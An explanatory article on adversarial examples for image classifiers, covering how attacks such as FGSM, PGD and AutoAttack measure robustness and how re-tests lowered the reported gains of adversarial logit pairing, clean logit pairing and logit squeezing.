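# Logit pairing, label smoothing and logit squeezing as defences against adversarial examples

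## Adversarial examples and how accuracy under attack is measured

An image classifier, usually a neural network, takes the pixel values of an image and assigns it to one of a fixed list of classes. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong class. Researchers have proposed many defences since discovering such images in the early 2010s, but other researchers have broken a large share of them. Logit pairing, logit squeezing and label smoothing require less computation than most defences. Each aims to make the classifier harder to fool by changing the training objective to shape the numbers it outputs. Papers reported high accuracy under attack for all three, but stronger attacks later lowered many of the figures. Interpreting these figures therefore requires understanding how the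 attacks work.

### Logits, margin and the perturbation limit

For every input x the network computes one score per class, z_1 to z_K. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The classifier picks the class with the largest logit, which is also the class with the largest probability. Training normally minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class y. The loss approaches zero as p_y approaches 1. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest logit of any other class, z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i. The classifier is correct when the margin is positive, and an attack succeeds when it makes the margin negative.

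Suppose a three-class network gives an image the logits 5, 3 and 0, and the first class is correct. The probabilities are then about 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006, the cross-entropy is 0.13 and the margin is 2.

An attack also needs a limit on how much the image may change. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe three common distances but decline to call any of them a perfect measure of what people see. Most of the work on logit penalties uses the L-infinity distance, the largest change to any pixel value. Under a perturbation limit ε, the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than ε. The usual limit is 8/255 of the full intensity range for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 0.3 of the range for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in nearly pure black and white. ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of larger photographs,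 is the hardest of the three standard test sets.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

The simplest attack comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The paper begins with a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Under an L-infinity limit, the most damaging perturbation changes every value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. If there are n values and the average size of a weight is m, the output shifts by εmn. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at ε = 8/255 the shift is about 96m, although each value contributes only a small part of it. At ε = 0.25, this perturbation raised a linear classifier's error from 1.6% to 99% on the task of telling handwritten 3s from 7s.

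For a deep network the same recipe is an approximation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the pixels, that is, how fast the loss would rise if each pixel grew a little, and takes one full step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one large step with many small ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. It runs as follows:

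1. Start at a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and move each pixel by a step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Project: pull any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit, and keep all pixels in the valid range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for k iterations.

A restart repeats the procedure from another random point, and the attacker keeps the most harmful result. Measured accuracy depends on the number of both iterations and restarts. Against an adversarially trained MNIST network, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy with 40 iterations and a single start, and 89.3% with 100 iterations and 20 starts. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after 7 iterations of PGD and 45.8% after 20.

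These attacks are untargeted, meaning they succeed if the model predicts any wrong class. A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong class. Reaching any single target is harder, but trying several targets in turn often works better than pushing away from the correct class in general. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran the same attack both ways. One CIFAR-10 model's accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted version and 35.93% under the targeted version with nine targets.

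### Which quantity the attack increases

The obvious loss for an attack is the cross-entropy that the network was trained on. Its gradient is

∇_x CE = −(1 − p_y) ∇_x z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇_x z_i

When the network is very confident, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so all the terms in the gradient are small. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so its small size doesn't matter unless the computer rounds it to zero. For example, multiplying the logits 5, 3 and 0 by 100 leaves the predicted class unchanged but reduces the second probability to about e^−200, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then zero, and the attack has no direction to follow.

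Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues with a PGD variant that used the cross-entropy loss, and the model still classified 79.67% of the test images correctly. A broader set of attacks reduced this to 40.22%. Dividing the logits by a constant, which does not change any prediction, made PGD on the cross-entropy far more effective.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven attack losses and preferred one built on the margin, now known as the CW loss, which in its untargeted form is max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y. They found that between an image and its adversarial version, the logits change almost linearly while the probabilities follow a steep S-curve. In their tests, the gradient of the cross-entropy objective averaged about 2^−20 at the original image and 2^−1 at the nearest adversarial example. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack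 Methods* (2020) reports that on one CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 100% of images with the logit loss and on 88.62% with a loss computed after softmax.

The margin loss still grows and shrinks with the logits, so Croce and Hein divided it by another difference of logits, the largest minus the third largest. In the example above, this "difference of logits ratio" is −2/5, and multiplying the logits by 100 doesn't change it. Logit squeezing and label smoothing both act on the size of the logits, so an attack whose strength depends on that size can weaken against them even if the model is no more robust.

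### Upper bounds and gradient masking

Robustness is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Accuracy under attack is the share it still classifies correctly after one particular attack. This is an upper bound on robustness, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that covers every allowed perturbation, which Carlini and Wagner note is much harder to obtain.

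For a few networks, both a lower and an upper bound on robust accuracy are known. Zhang and colleagues trained an MNIST network to be provably robust, and the proof covers 93.32% of test images at ε = 0.3. The network still classified 93.96% correctly under Croce and Hein's attacks, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, which are 0.64 points apart. The original paper had reported 96.38% under attack, which is also a valid upper bound but a looser one. Most networks have no useful lower bound, so nobody knows how loose the upper bound is until someone finds a better attack. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) explicitly labels its figures as upper bounds. On one adversarially trained MNIST classifier, its bound and the bound from a PGD attack differed by more than 22 points.

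In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out that ordinary test error is an unbiased estimate of the error on new data, whereas error measured under attack can only underestimate the true worst-case error. They call the gap between the true worst-case loss and the measured loss a model's obscurity to the attack. A defence can therefore score well either because it has few adversarial examples or because it has many that the attack fails to find, and the score alone does not distinguish the two cases.

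The commonest cause of obscurity is gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, apply the term to a defence that lacks useful gradients for generating adversarial examples. An image with a single pixel is enough to show the effect. Let the limit be 8 intensity levels either way, and let the margin depend on the change to the pixel in straight segments between these points:

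| Change to the pixel | −8 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +6 | +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 | −1 |

Any change above +6 is adversarial. At the original image, the margin falls towards the left, away from the adversarial region. FGSM jumps to −8, where the margin is 5, and fails. PGD from the original image with a step of 1 moves to −1 and then back and forth around that dip, so more iterations do not help. A random start can help because the slope leads to +8 from any point to the right of +1, and these points make up 7/16 of the allowed range. A single random start thus fails 56% of the time, while ten starts all fail about 0.3% of the time. With thousands of pixels, random starts can fail far more often.

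Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found a bump of this kind in a real ImageNet network trained partly on one-step adversarial examples. The loss curved sharply next to the data points, and the gradient there was a poor guide to the loss further out. The gradient pointed in unhelpful directions, but the surface was not flat, as the average gradient was larger than in an ordinary network of the same design (0.17 against 0.10).

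Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference that were claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. Athalye and colleagues observe that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, while its proponents must show that no attack can work.

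### Attacks that do not rely on the local slope

All the attacks so far are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. A transfer attack makes adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another. It should be weaker because it uses less information. This held for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which was 64.2% accurate on 7-step PGD examples from an independently trained copy and 50.0% accurate on examples computed on the network itself. Tramèr and colleagues found the reverse with their masked network, which misclassified 26.6% of one-step examples computed on itself and 36.3% of examples from a different, undefended network.

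A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness, however, because the model used to make the examples and the model under attack may have different weaknesses. Uesato and colleagues tested a denoising defence that had won a public competition. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 75% against examples made on the undefended classifier, but fell to 0% when they ran PGD through the denoiser and classifier together.

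The same group turned an older optimisation method, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), into an attack that needs no gradients. It draws a random vector v whose entries are all +1 or −1, evaluates the margin f at x + cv and x − cv for some probing distance c, and takes the difference as an estimate of the slope:

g = (f(x + cv) − f(x − cv)) · v / (2c)

The attack averages many such estimates, takes a step that lowers the margin and projects as PGD does. Because c is finite, the estimate can reach across small bumps. In the one-pixel example, probing 3 levels to each side of the original image gives margins of 1.5 on the right and 2.5 on the left, so the attack correctly moves right. SPSA needs orders of magnitude more computation than a gradient attack. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, only 0.2% of images withstood PGD but not SPSA. Uesato and colleagues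 took this as evidence, though far from conclusive, that such networks do not mask their gradients.

AutoAttack, the broader set of attacks in Croce and Hein's paper, combines four methods with fixed settings, so they don't need tuning for each defence. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a targeted form of the logit ratio. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses only the network's output scores. For 48 of 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the paper that introduced the model, and for 13 of them the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

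AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Reporting each attack separately can understate the network's vulnerability, as Goodfellow (2018) explains in *New CleverHans Feature*. If ten attacks each fool the network on a different tenth of the images, each has an error rate of 10%, but an attacker who could choose the best attack for each image would always succeed. Even the combined error rate is only a lower bound on the true error rate.

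### Adversarial training and the indirect alternatives

The most direct defence is to train on the attacker's own problem. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max objective, in which θ stands for the network's weights and δ for the perturbation:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on its results. In practice, adversarial training runs a few steps of PGD on every batch against the current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed batch. Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much computation as a normal training update, so k steps multiply the training time by roughly k. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps on CIFAR-10, and the 7 attack steps plus the weight update take about eight times as long as an ordinary update. Adversarial training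 also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3% with the same architecture.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained with k = 1 in 2014, and the error of their MNIST network under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But one-step training also produced the masked network that Tramèr and colleagues studied, because weakening the attack lowered the training loss as much as making the network more robust did.

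An indirect regulariser leaves out the inner maximisation. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) formalises this distinction. In its framework, label smoothing softens the training labels and then minimises the average loss, without searching over a set of alternatives. The search for bad cases happens in a separate stage, which perturbs the inputs by projected gradient steps.

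The methods differ in whether training requires an attack. Label smoothing changes only the targets, giving the wrong classes a small probability. Logit squeezing penalises the size of the logits, and clean logit pairing (CLP) penalises the difference between the logits of two randomly chosen unperturbed images. None of these three needs adversarial examples during training, and each adds almost no computation. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) penalises the difference between the logits of an image and those of its adversarial version. It has to run an attack on every batch, so it takes about as much computation as adversarial training. Only its added penalty encourages robustness indirectly.

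A penalty on outputs at unperturbed images constrains the network at those images, but an attacker moves away from them. By Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, an attack can lower the margin by up to ε times the sum of the absolute values of the margin's gradient components, so to a first approximation an image is safe if its margin exceeds that product. Dividing all logits by ten divides both the margin and its gradient by ten, which leaves the same images exposed. A logit penalty can therefore add robustness only if it reduces the gradient relative to the margin, or if it changes the margin's curvature so that the margin falls less than the linear estimate predicts.

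## Adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet

Before 2018, no defended model had correctly classified more than a percent or two of ImageNet images under a many-step white-box attack. Adversarial training with PGD had worked on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but nobody had reported running it successfully on ImageNet, where it takes especially large amounts of computation. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran a version of it on ImageNet and measured 3.9% accuracy under attack. Adding a penalty on the logits raised this to 27.9%.

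### Mixed batches and the pairing penalty

The min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues uses only perturbed images. Kannan and colleagues got better results from mixed batches, which contain every image twice, once unperturbed ("clean") and once after a PGD attack. Training then minimises the sum of two losses:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) + L(θ, x, y) ]

The second term helps to preserve accuracy on ordinary images. Write J for this mixed loss on a batch of m images, x_i for a clean image, x̃_i for its adversarial version and z(x) for the vector of logits. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) minimises

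J + λ · (1/m) Σ_i ‖z(x_i) − z(x̃_i)‖²

The weight λ was 1 on MNIST and 0.5 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Varying λ between roughly 0.2 and 1 made little difference on MNIST, and values above 2 gave no benefit on SVHN.

Ordinary adversarial training labels a perturbed picture of a cat "cat", but nothing in its loss links that picture to the clean one it was made from. Suppose the clean picture has logits of 5, 3 and 0 for cat, dog and truck, and the adversarial version has 6, 0 and 3. The adversarial version's cross-entropy is about 0.05, lower than the clean picture's 0.13, so adversarial training has almost nothing left to correct. But the second-highest class has changed from dog to truck, and the pairing penalty is 1 + 9 + 9 = 19. This penalty pushes the network to give both versions the same score for each class. Kannan and colleagues hypothesised that this favours features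 that belong to the object, such as the position of a cat's ears, over features that a small perturbation can switch on or off.

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* includes no direct test of that hypothesis, and one of its controls fits it poorly. Pairing random clean images gives no information about where an adversarial image came from, yet it also produced high accuracy under attack on MNIST and SVHN. The penalty also falls when all the logits shrink, so part of ALP's effect may come from smaller logits rather than from pairing.

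### The attack behind the 27.9%

On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues used targeted adversarial examples for both training and testing. Many of the 1,000 classes are similar, such as related breeds of dog, and an untargeted attack can succeed by making the model mistake one breed for another. Following Athalye and colleagues, they did not consider such a mistake a meaningful failure.

Their suite contained eight single-step and multi-step attacks, each targeting either a random class or the class with the lowest predicted probability. No attack changed a pixel by more than 16/255 in total or 2/255 per step, and none took more than ten steps. Each accuracy they reported is the lowest across the suite.

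Under these attacks, an ordinarily trained InceptionV3, a standard image network, had 0.7% accuracy, and the best earlier defence had 1.5%. Accuracy was 3.9% with mixed adversarial training and 27.9% with ALP. The correct class was among the five highest-scoring classes for 55.4% of the attacked images with ALP, compared with 10.3% without it. A second architecture, ResNet-101, reached 30.2% accuracy with ALP. Accuracy on clean images was 72%, which Kannan and colleagues called a slight dip. Under transfer attacks, accuracy was 46.7% with ALP and 36.5% without it.

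Training on ImageNet took about six days on 53 machines with one graphics processor each. Pairing improved accuracy much more on ImageNet than on the other datasets. The gain under PGD was 24 points on ImageNet, compared with about 3 points each on MNIST (from 93.2% to 96.4%) and SVHN (from 44.4% to 46.9%).

A pixel that starts at its original value needs eight of the attack's ten steps, at 2/255 each, to reach the perturbation limit of 16/255, which leaves two steps for any change of direction. A pixel that starts at one end of the allowed range would need 16 steps to reach the other end. An attack this short can work on a smooth loss surface, where the first gradient points roughly the right way, but it has little chance to recover from a bad start. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no proof of robustness and that others might develop attacks against their models.

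### The re-test with more steps

A few months later, in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked a network that Kannan and colleagues had released with their code. They first raised the number of PGD steps in the released evaluation script from the default of 20 to 100, which cut the accuracy sharply. They then wrote their own standard PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, or until it converged, with the same limit of 16/255.

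Under this attack, the network classified 0.6% of the images correctly and assigned 98.6% to the target class that the attacker had chosen at random. An untargeted version reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

The attack followed the same kind of gradient within the same limit as the earlier one, and differed mainly in running longer. Engstrom and colleagues also tracked the loss at each step and found that attacks on the ALP network generally took more steps to converge than attacks on an ordinarily trained network. At 16/255 both networks fell to roughly 0% accuracy, so ALP had slowed the search for adversarial examples without removing them.

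### Three suspected causes

Engstrom and colleagues pointed to two features of the training and one of the resulting network. The first was the loss on clean images, which the min-max objective does not include. They wrote ALP's objective as the cross-entropy on clean images only, plus the pairing penalty. This differs from the mixed loss in the original paper but fits the network they attacked. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) note in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that, apart from the penalty, this network was trained only on clean examples.

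Without a cross-entropy term on the adversarial images, only the pairing penalty discourages a change of class. Its effect can be weak because it depends on how far the logits move, not on whether the predicted class changes. For example, a network with small logits might give a clean image logits of 1.0, 0.5 and 0 and its adversarial version 0.7, 0.8 and 0. The predicted class has changed, but the squared difference is only 0.18. A cross-entropy term on the adversarial image would add about 0.96 to the loss.

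Training on targeted examples weakens the inner attack, which then pushes each image towards one class instead of maximising the loss. That class may be far harder to reach than a neighbouring one, so a network can learn to resist being pushed from "terrier" towards "aeroplane" and still confuse two breeds of terrier. Engstrom and colleagues argued that the advice to evaluate ImageNet classifiers with targeted attacks does not extend to training them that way, and that a defence against targeted attacks alone is weaker than one against untargeted attacks.

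Finally, they plotted the loss around individual test images, moving the input along the sign of the gradient and along a random vector of +1s and −1s. Around some images the ALP network had a lower, bumpier loss surface than the ordinary network. As in the one-pixel example, the local slope leads away from the adversarial region, which explains why attacks of ten or twenty steps made the network look more robust than it was.

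The training procedure may produce such bumps. The penalty compares the logits of the clean image with those of the image the training attack finds. If that attack gets stuck close to the clean image, the two sets of logits barely differ and the penalty is small, even when harmful images lie elsewhere within the limit. One-step adversarial training had produced a masked network in a similar way.

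However, a bumpy loss surface does not prove that a network lacks robustness. Mosbach and colleagues trained an MNIST network with ALP and found a local maximum of the loss at the clean images, which makes gradient attacks harder. The network still classified 88.9% of images correctly after 10,000 restarts of the attack.

### The unreleased models

In private correspondence, Kannan and colleagues accepted the re-test's result but said the figures in their paper came from different models, which they had not released. The paper did use different models, InceptionV3 and ResNet-101, whereas the re-test attacked a ResNet-v2-50 for ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, according to its code repository, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, measured 49.0% clean accuracy for a public ALP ResNet-50, well below the paper's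 72%.

The re-test therefore refutes only the robustness of the released network. The 27.9% remains an upper bound for a different network, and outsiders could not run a longer attack on the unreleased models. The paper's formula also includes cross-entropy on adversarial images, which the released network's training lacked, and it is unclear how much this term would have helped at this scale.

The indirect evidence suggests that the published figure was much too high. Kannan and colleagues released a second network, trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned with ALP on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller set of 64-by-64 images in 200 classes. Mosbach and colleagues first attacked it with ten steps of 2/255, the maximum settings in the original paper, and measured 31.8% accuracy, close to the published results for ImageNet. With 400 steps of 4/255 the accuracy was 10.0%, and with 100 restarts it was 3.6%.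 A network can therefore keep about 30% accuracy under an attack of the original strength even though its robust accuracy is at most 3.6%.

A later benchmark, *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021), reports even less favourable results. An ImageNet ResNet-50 trained with ALP had 0.4% accuracy under PGD and 0.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 5.5% and 0.2% for their network with PGD adversarial training. Adversarial training on ImageNet can also exceed the 3.9% baseline in the original ALP paper. Dong and colleagues compared eight ImageNet models, including one trained with ALP, and the most robust to white-box attacks was a larger network with built-in denoising layers, trained with PGD adversarial training.

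ALP made networks more stable under random disturbances. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tested a public Tiny ImageNet ResNet-50 fine-tuned with ALP on sequences of images with gradually changing noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. The network's predictions flipped between successive images 41% less often than the baseline's. In Guo and colleagues' measurements of how far an ImageNet image can move before the predicted class changes, ALP increased the distance noticeably in random directions but hardly at all in the direction of an attack. The shortest distance across a set of random directions averaged 45.2 with ALP and 35.2 with ordinary training. Along the direction of an attack, the class changed after an average of 3.0 very small steps with ALP and 2.2 without it.

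### Other datasets and training mixes

Mosbach and colleagues also trained networks from scratch, with and without ALP, and varied the share of adversarial images in the cross-entropy loss. The table gives accuracy under their strongest PGD attack, which used 200 steps and 10,000 restarts on MNIST, and 400 steps and 100 restarts on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The perturbation limit was 0.3 for MNIST and 16/255 for the other two, which is twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, both the training and test attacks were targeted.

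| Images in the cross-entropy | MNIST, no ALP | MNIST, ALP | CIFAR-10, no ALP | CIFAR-10, ALP | Tiny ImageNet, no ALP | Tiny ImageNet, ALP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 0.0% | 88.9% | 0.0% | 10.7% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Half clean, half adversarial | 88.2% | 89.9% | 7.3% | 10.5% | 9.4% | 13.5% |
| Adversarial only | 88.0% | 85.7% | 6.7% | 6.4% | 16.3% | 16.5% |

On MNIST, adding ALP to adversarial training made little difference. Accuracy rose by 1.7 points with mixed batches and fell by 2.3 points with adversarial images only. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images and has a sampling error of about one point, so neither change is strong evidence of an effect. ALP with cross-entropy on clean images only did about as well as adversarial training. This version still runs a PGD attack on every batch, and the penalty compares the results with the clean images. On this easy dataset,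 that comparison can evidently replace the missing cross-entropy on adversarial images.

The CIFAR-10 results are more favourable to ALP. Networks trained with ALP kept 10.7% accuracy when the cross-entropy used only clean images and 10.5% when it used mixed batches, against 7.3% for mixed adversarial training alone. This gap is unlikely to be sampling error. But a classifier that gave every image the same label would score 10% under any attack, since the ten classes are equally common, so none of these networks offers much protection at 16/255. Guo and colleagues found a gain of similar size under AutoAttack, from 34.5% with PGD adversarial training to 37.7% with ALP, while clean accuracy fell from 78.7% to 74.5%. Their much higher accuracies under attack suggest a smaller perturbation limit, which their main text does not give.

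On Tiny ImageNet, ALP added 4.1 points to mixed adversarial training. When training used only adversarial images, ALP added 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Pairing helps most when the cross-entropy loss leaves out some of the adversarial images, and adds almost nothing when the loss includes them all.

Further runs by Mosbach and colleagues bear on Engstrom and colleagues' objection to targeted training. In mixed batches, switching from targeted to untargeted examples raised accuracy under the strongest random-target attack from 9.4% to 17.9% without ALP and from 13.5% to 20.1% with it. They took this as confirmation of the objection. The evidence is less clear for training on adversarial images only, where the switch lowered accuracy under attack from 16.3% to 12.5% and left clean accuracy at just 19.6%. With untargeted examples in mixed batches, ALP again lowered clean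 accuracy, from 54.7% to 37.4%, while adding 2.2 points under attack.

None of this contradicts the ImageNet re-test. Engstrom and colleagues attacked a single network, trained with cross-entropy on clean images only. Its nearest counterpart in the table, the Tiny ImageNet network in the top row, was also almost completely vulnerable, with 0.8% accuracy under attack. The released Tiny ImageNet network kept 3.6%, but it was a different model with different training data. ALP retained robustness only on simpler datasets or when the cross-entropy included adversarial images, and the re-test covered neither case. Engstrom and colleagues also checked whether a network came near its advertised accuracy, while Mosbach and colleagues measured what ALP adds to a given training method. Under the strongest attacks used by Mosbach and colleagues, the largest gain over adversarial training was 6.7 points,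 far short of the 24 points claimed for ImageNet. That gain was on Tiny ImageNet, with training on mixed batches containing untargeted adversarial examples and a test attack aimed at the least likely class.

Even these smaller gains are differences between upper bounds on robust accuracy, and Mosbach and colleagues left open whether they reflect robustness or a distorted loss surface. The CIFAR-10 gain looks more reliable than the Tiny ImageNet gain. On CIFAR-10, 100 restarts lowered the accuracy of the ALP network trained with cross-entropy on clean images only from 11.7% to just 10.7%, and plots of its loss surface suggested that gradient steps could follow it. On Tiny ImageNet, 100 restarts lowered the mixed-batch ALP network's accuracy from 18.7% to 13.5%, so a longer attack could well lower it further.

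## Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing

Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, the two penalties in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* that need less computation, both came from an experiment meant to explain ALP. Kannan and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of the pairing penalty from the effect of matching each image with its own adversarial version, so they ran an ablation, which removes one part of a method to see what it contributes. They kept the penalty but applied it to pairs of randomly chosen clean images.

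Two random images usually belong to different classes, so this penalty pushes the network to give, for example, a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 7 similar logits, which seems to work against classification. The researchers were surprised to find that the networks kept high accuracy under attack on MNIST and SVHN, and they proposed clean logit pairing (CLP) as a method worth studying in its own right.

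### The two losses

CLP pairs each image in the first half of a batch of m images with one in the second half. With J_clean for the ordinary training loss on clean images, it minimises

J_clean + λ · (2/m) Σ_{i=1}^{m/2} ‖z(x_i) − z(x_{i+m/2})‖²

Kannan and colleagues suspected that CLP worked by making the logits smaller, which would penalise the network for overconfidence. They tested this by penalising the size of the logits directly and called the result logit squeezing. They described the penalty only in words, as one on the norm of the logits. With a squared norm, the loss is

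J_clean + λ · (1/m) Σ_i ‖z(x_i)‖²

In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) write the penalty as a single unsquared norm over all the logits in the batch. The squared and unsquared penalties both pull the logits towards zero, but the same λ gives them different strengths.

### Why pairing random images shrinks the logits

Draw two images independently and call their logit vectors z and z′. Both vectors have the same mean μ. Let V = E‖z − μ‖² be the total variance, which is the variance of each class's logit across images, added up over the classes. Then

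E‖z − z′‖² = E‖(z − μ) − (z′ − μ)‖² = V + V − 2 E[(z − μ) · (z′ − μ)] = 2V

The last expectation is zero because the images are independent and each deviation from the mean averages to zero. The same expansion for squeezing gives

E‖z‖² = V + ‖μ‖²

Clean logit pairing (CLP) penalises how much the logits vary from image to image, regardless of their mean. Logit squeezing penalises the same variance plus the squared length of the mean logit vector.

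Suppose there are three equally common classes, and a network always gives the correct class a logit of 6 and the other two 0. Each logit averages 2 across images, and the total variance V is 24. Two random images have different classes two-thirds of the time, and the squared distance between their logits is then 72, so the CLP penalty averages 48. The squeezing penalty is 36, of which 12 comes from the mean. Subtracting 2 from every logit leaves the probabilities and the CLP penalty unchanged but lowers the squeezing penalty to 24. The CLP penalty is then exactly twice the squeezing penalty, so CLP amounts to squeezing with twice the weight.

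From there, the network can lower either penalty only by narrowing the gap between the correct logit and the others, but widening that gap lowers the cross-entropy loss. In this example, with squeezing at λ = 0.5, the two effects balance at a gap of about 0.73. The network still makes the same predictions, but the probability it gives the correct class falls from 99.5% at a gap of 6 to 51%.

A network can lower both penalties by scaling down its last layer, but, like dividing all logits by ten, this leaves the same images vulnerable to attack. If the penalties do make the network more robust, they must do so by changing it in some other way, and the derivation gives no reason to expect that they will.

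### The 2018 results and the role of noise

Kannan and colleagues compared clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, which take little compute, with mixed adversarial training. The white-box attack on MNIST was PGD with 40 steps of 0.01, a perturbation limit of 0.3 and a single random start. On SVHN, it used 10 steps of 3/255 and a limit of 12/255.

| Dataset | Training | White-box PGD | Transfer attack | Clean images |
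|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mixed adversarial training | 93.2% | 96.0% | 98.8% |
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 86.4% | 96.8% | 99.0% |
| SVHN | Mixed adversarial training | 44.4% | 55.4% | 96.9% |
| SVHN | CLP | 39.1% | 55.8% | 95.5% |

The penalties scored within 7 points of adversarial training under the white-box attack and slightly above it under the transfer attack. The extra computation grows only with the number of logits, not with the size of the network or images or the number of attack steps. Kannan and colleagues hoped that CLP would lead to defences that need almost no extra computation.

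Part of the gain came from Gaussian noise, which Kannan and colleagues added to the training images before applying CLP or squeezing. The 86.4% is therefore a result for squeezing and noise together, and their best CLP results also depended on the noise. On MNIST, noise alone raised accuracy under PGD from almost zero to about 25%. Shafahi and colleagues later found that squeezing and noise worked much better together on the same dataset. After equally long training, accuracy under 40-step PGD was 0% with squeezing alone, about 11–12% with noise alone and 72–79% with both.

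### The re-test

Kannan and colleagues never released their CLP and logit squeezing networks, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own, also with Gaussian noise. For MNIST they used the same small architecture, a penalty weight of 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. They also trained networks for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, where Kannan and colleagues had not reported results for these penalties.

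They attacked each network in three stages. The first was a short attack of 40 steps of 2.55/255 on MNIST, as in the original evaluation, and 10 steps of 2/255 on the other datasets. The second was a long attack of 200 steps of 50/255 on MNIST and 400 steps of 4/255 on the others. The third repeated the long attack from 10,000 random starts on MNIST and 100 on the others. The perturbation limits were the same as in their ALP tests. The rows for adversarial training refer to networks trained on adversarial images only.

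| Dataset | Training | Clean images | Short attack | Long attack | Long attack with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CLP | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST | Adversarial training | 98.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CLP | 73.9% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
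| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 65.7% | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | CLP | 48.5% | 12.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Logit squeezing | 49.4% | 12.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial training | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

On MNIST, the squeezed network's accuracy was 65.6 points lower under the full attack than under the short attack, while the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 7.2 points lower. Ten thousand restarts do not break every network, so the collapse of CLP and squeezing is due at least partly to those networks and not just to the amount of computation used to attack them.

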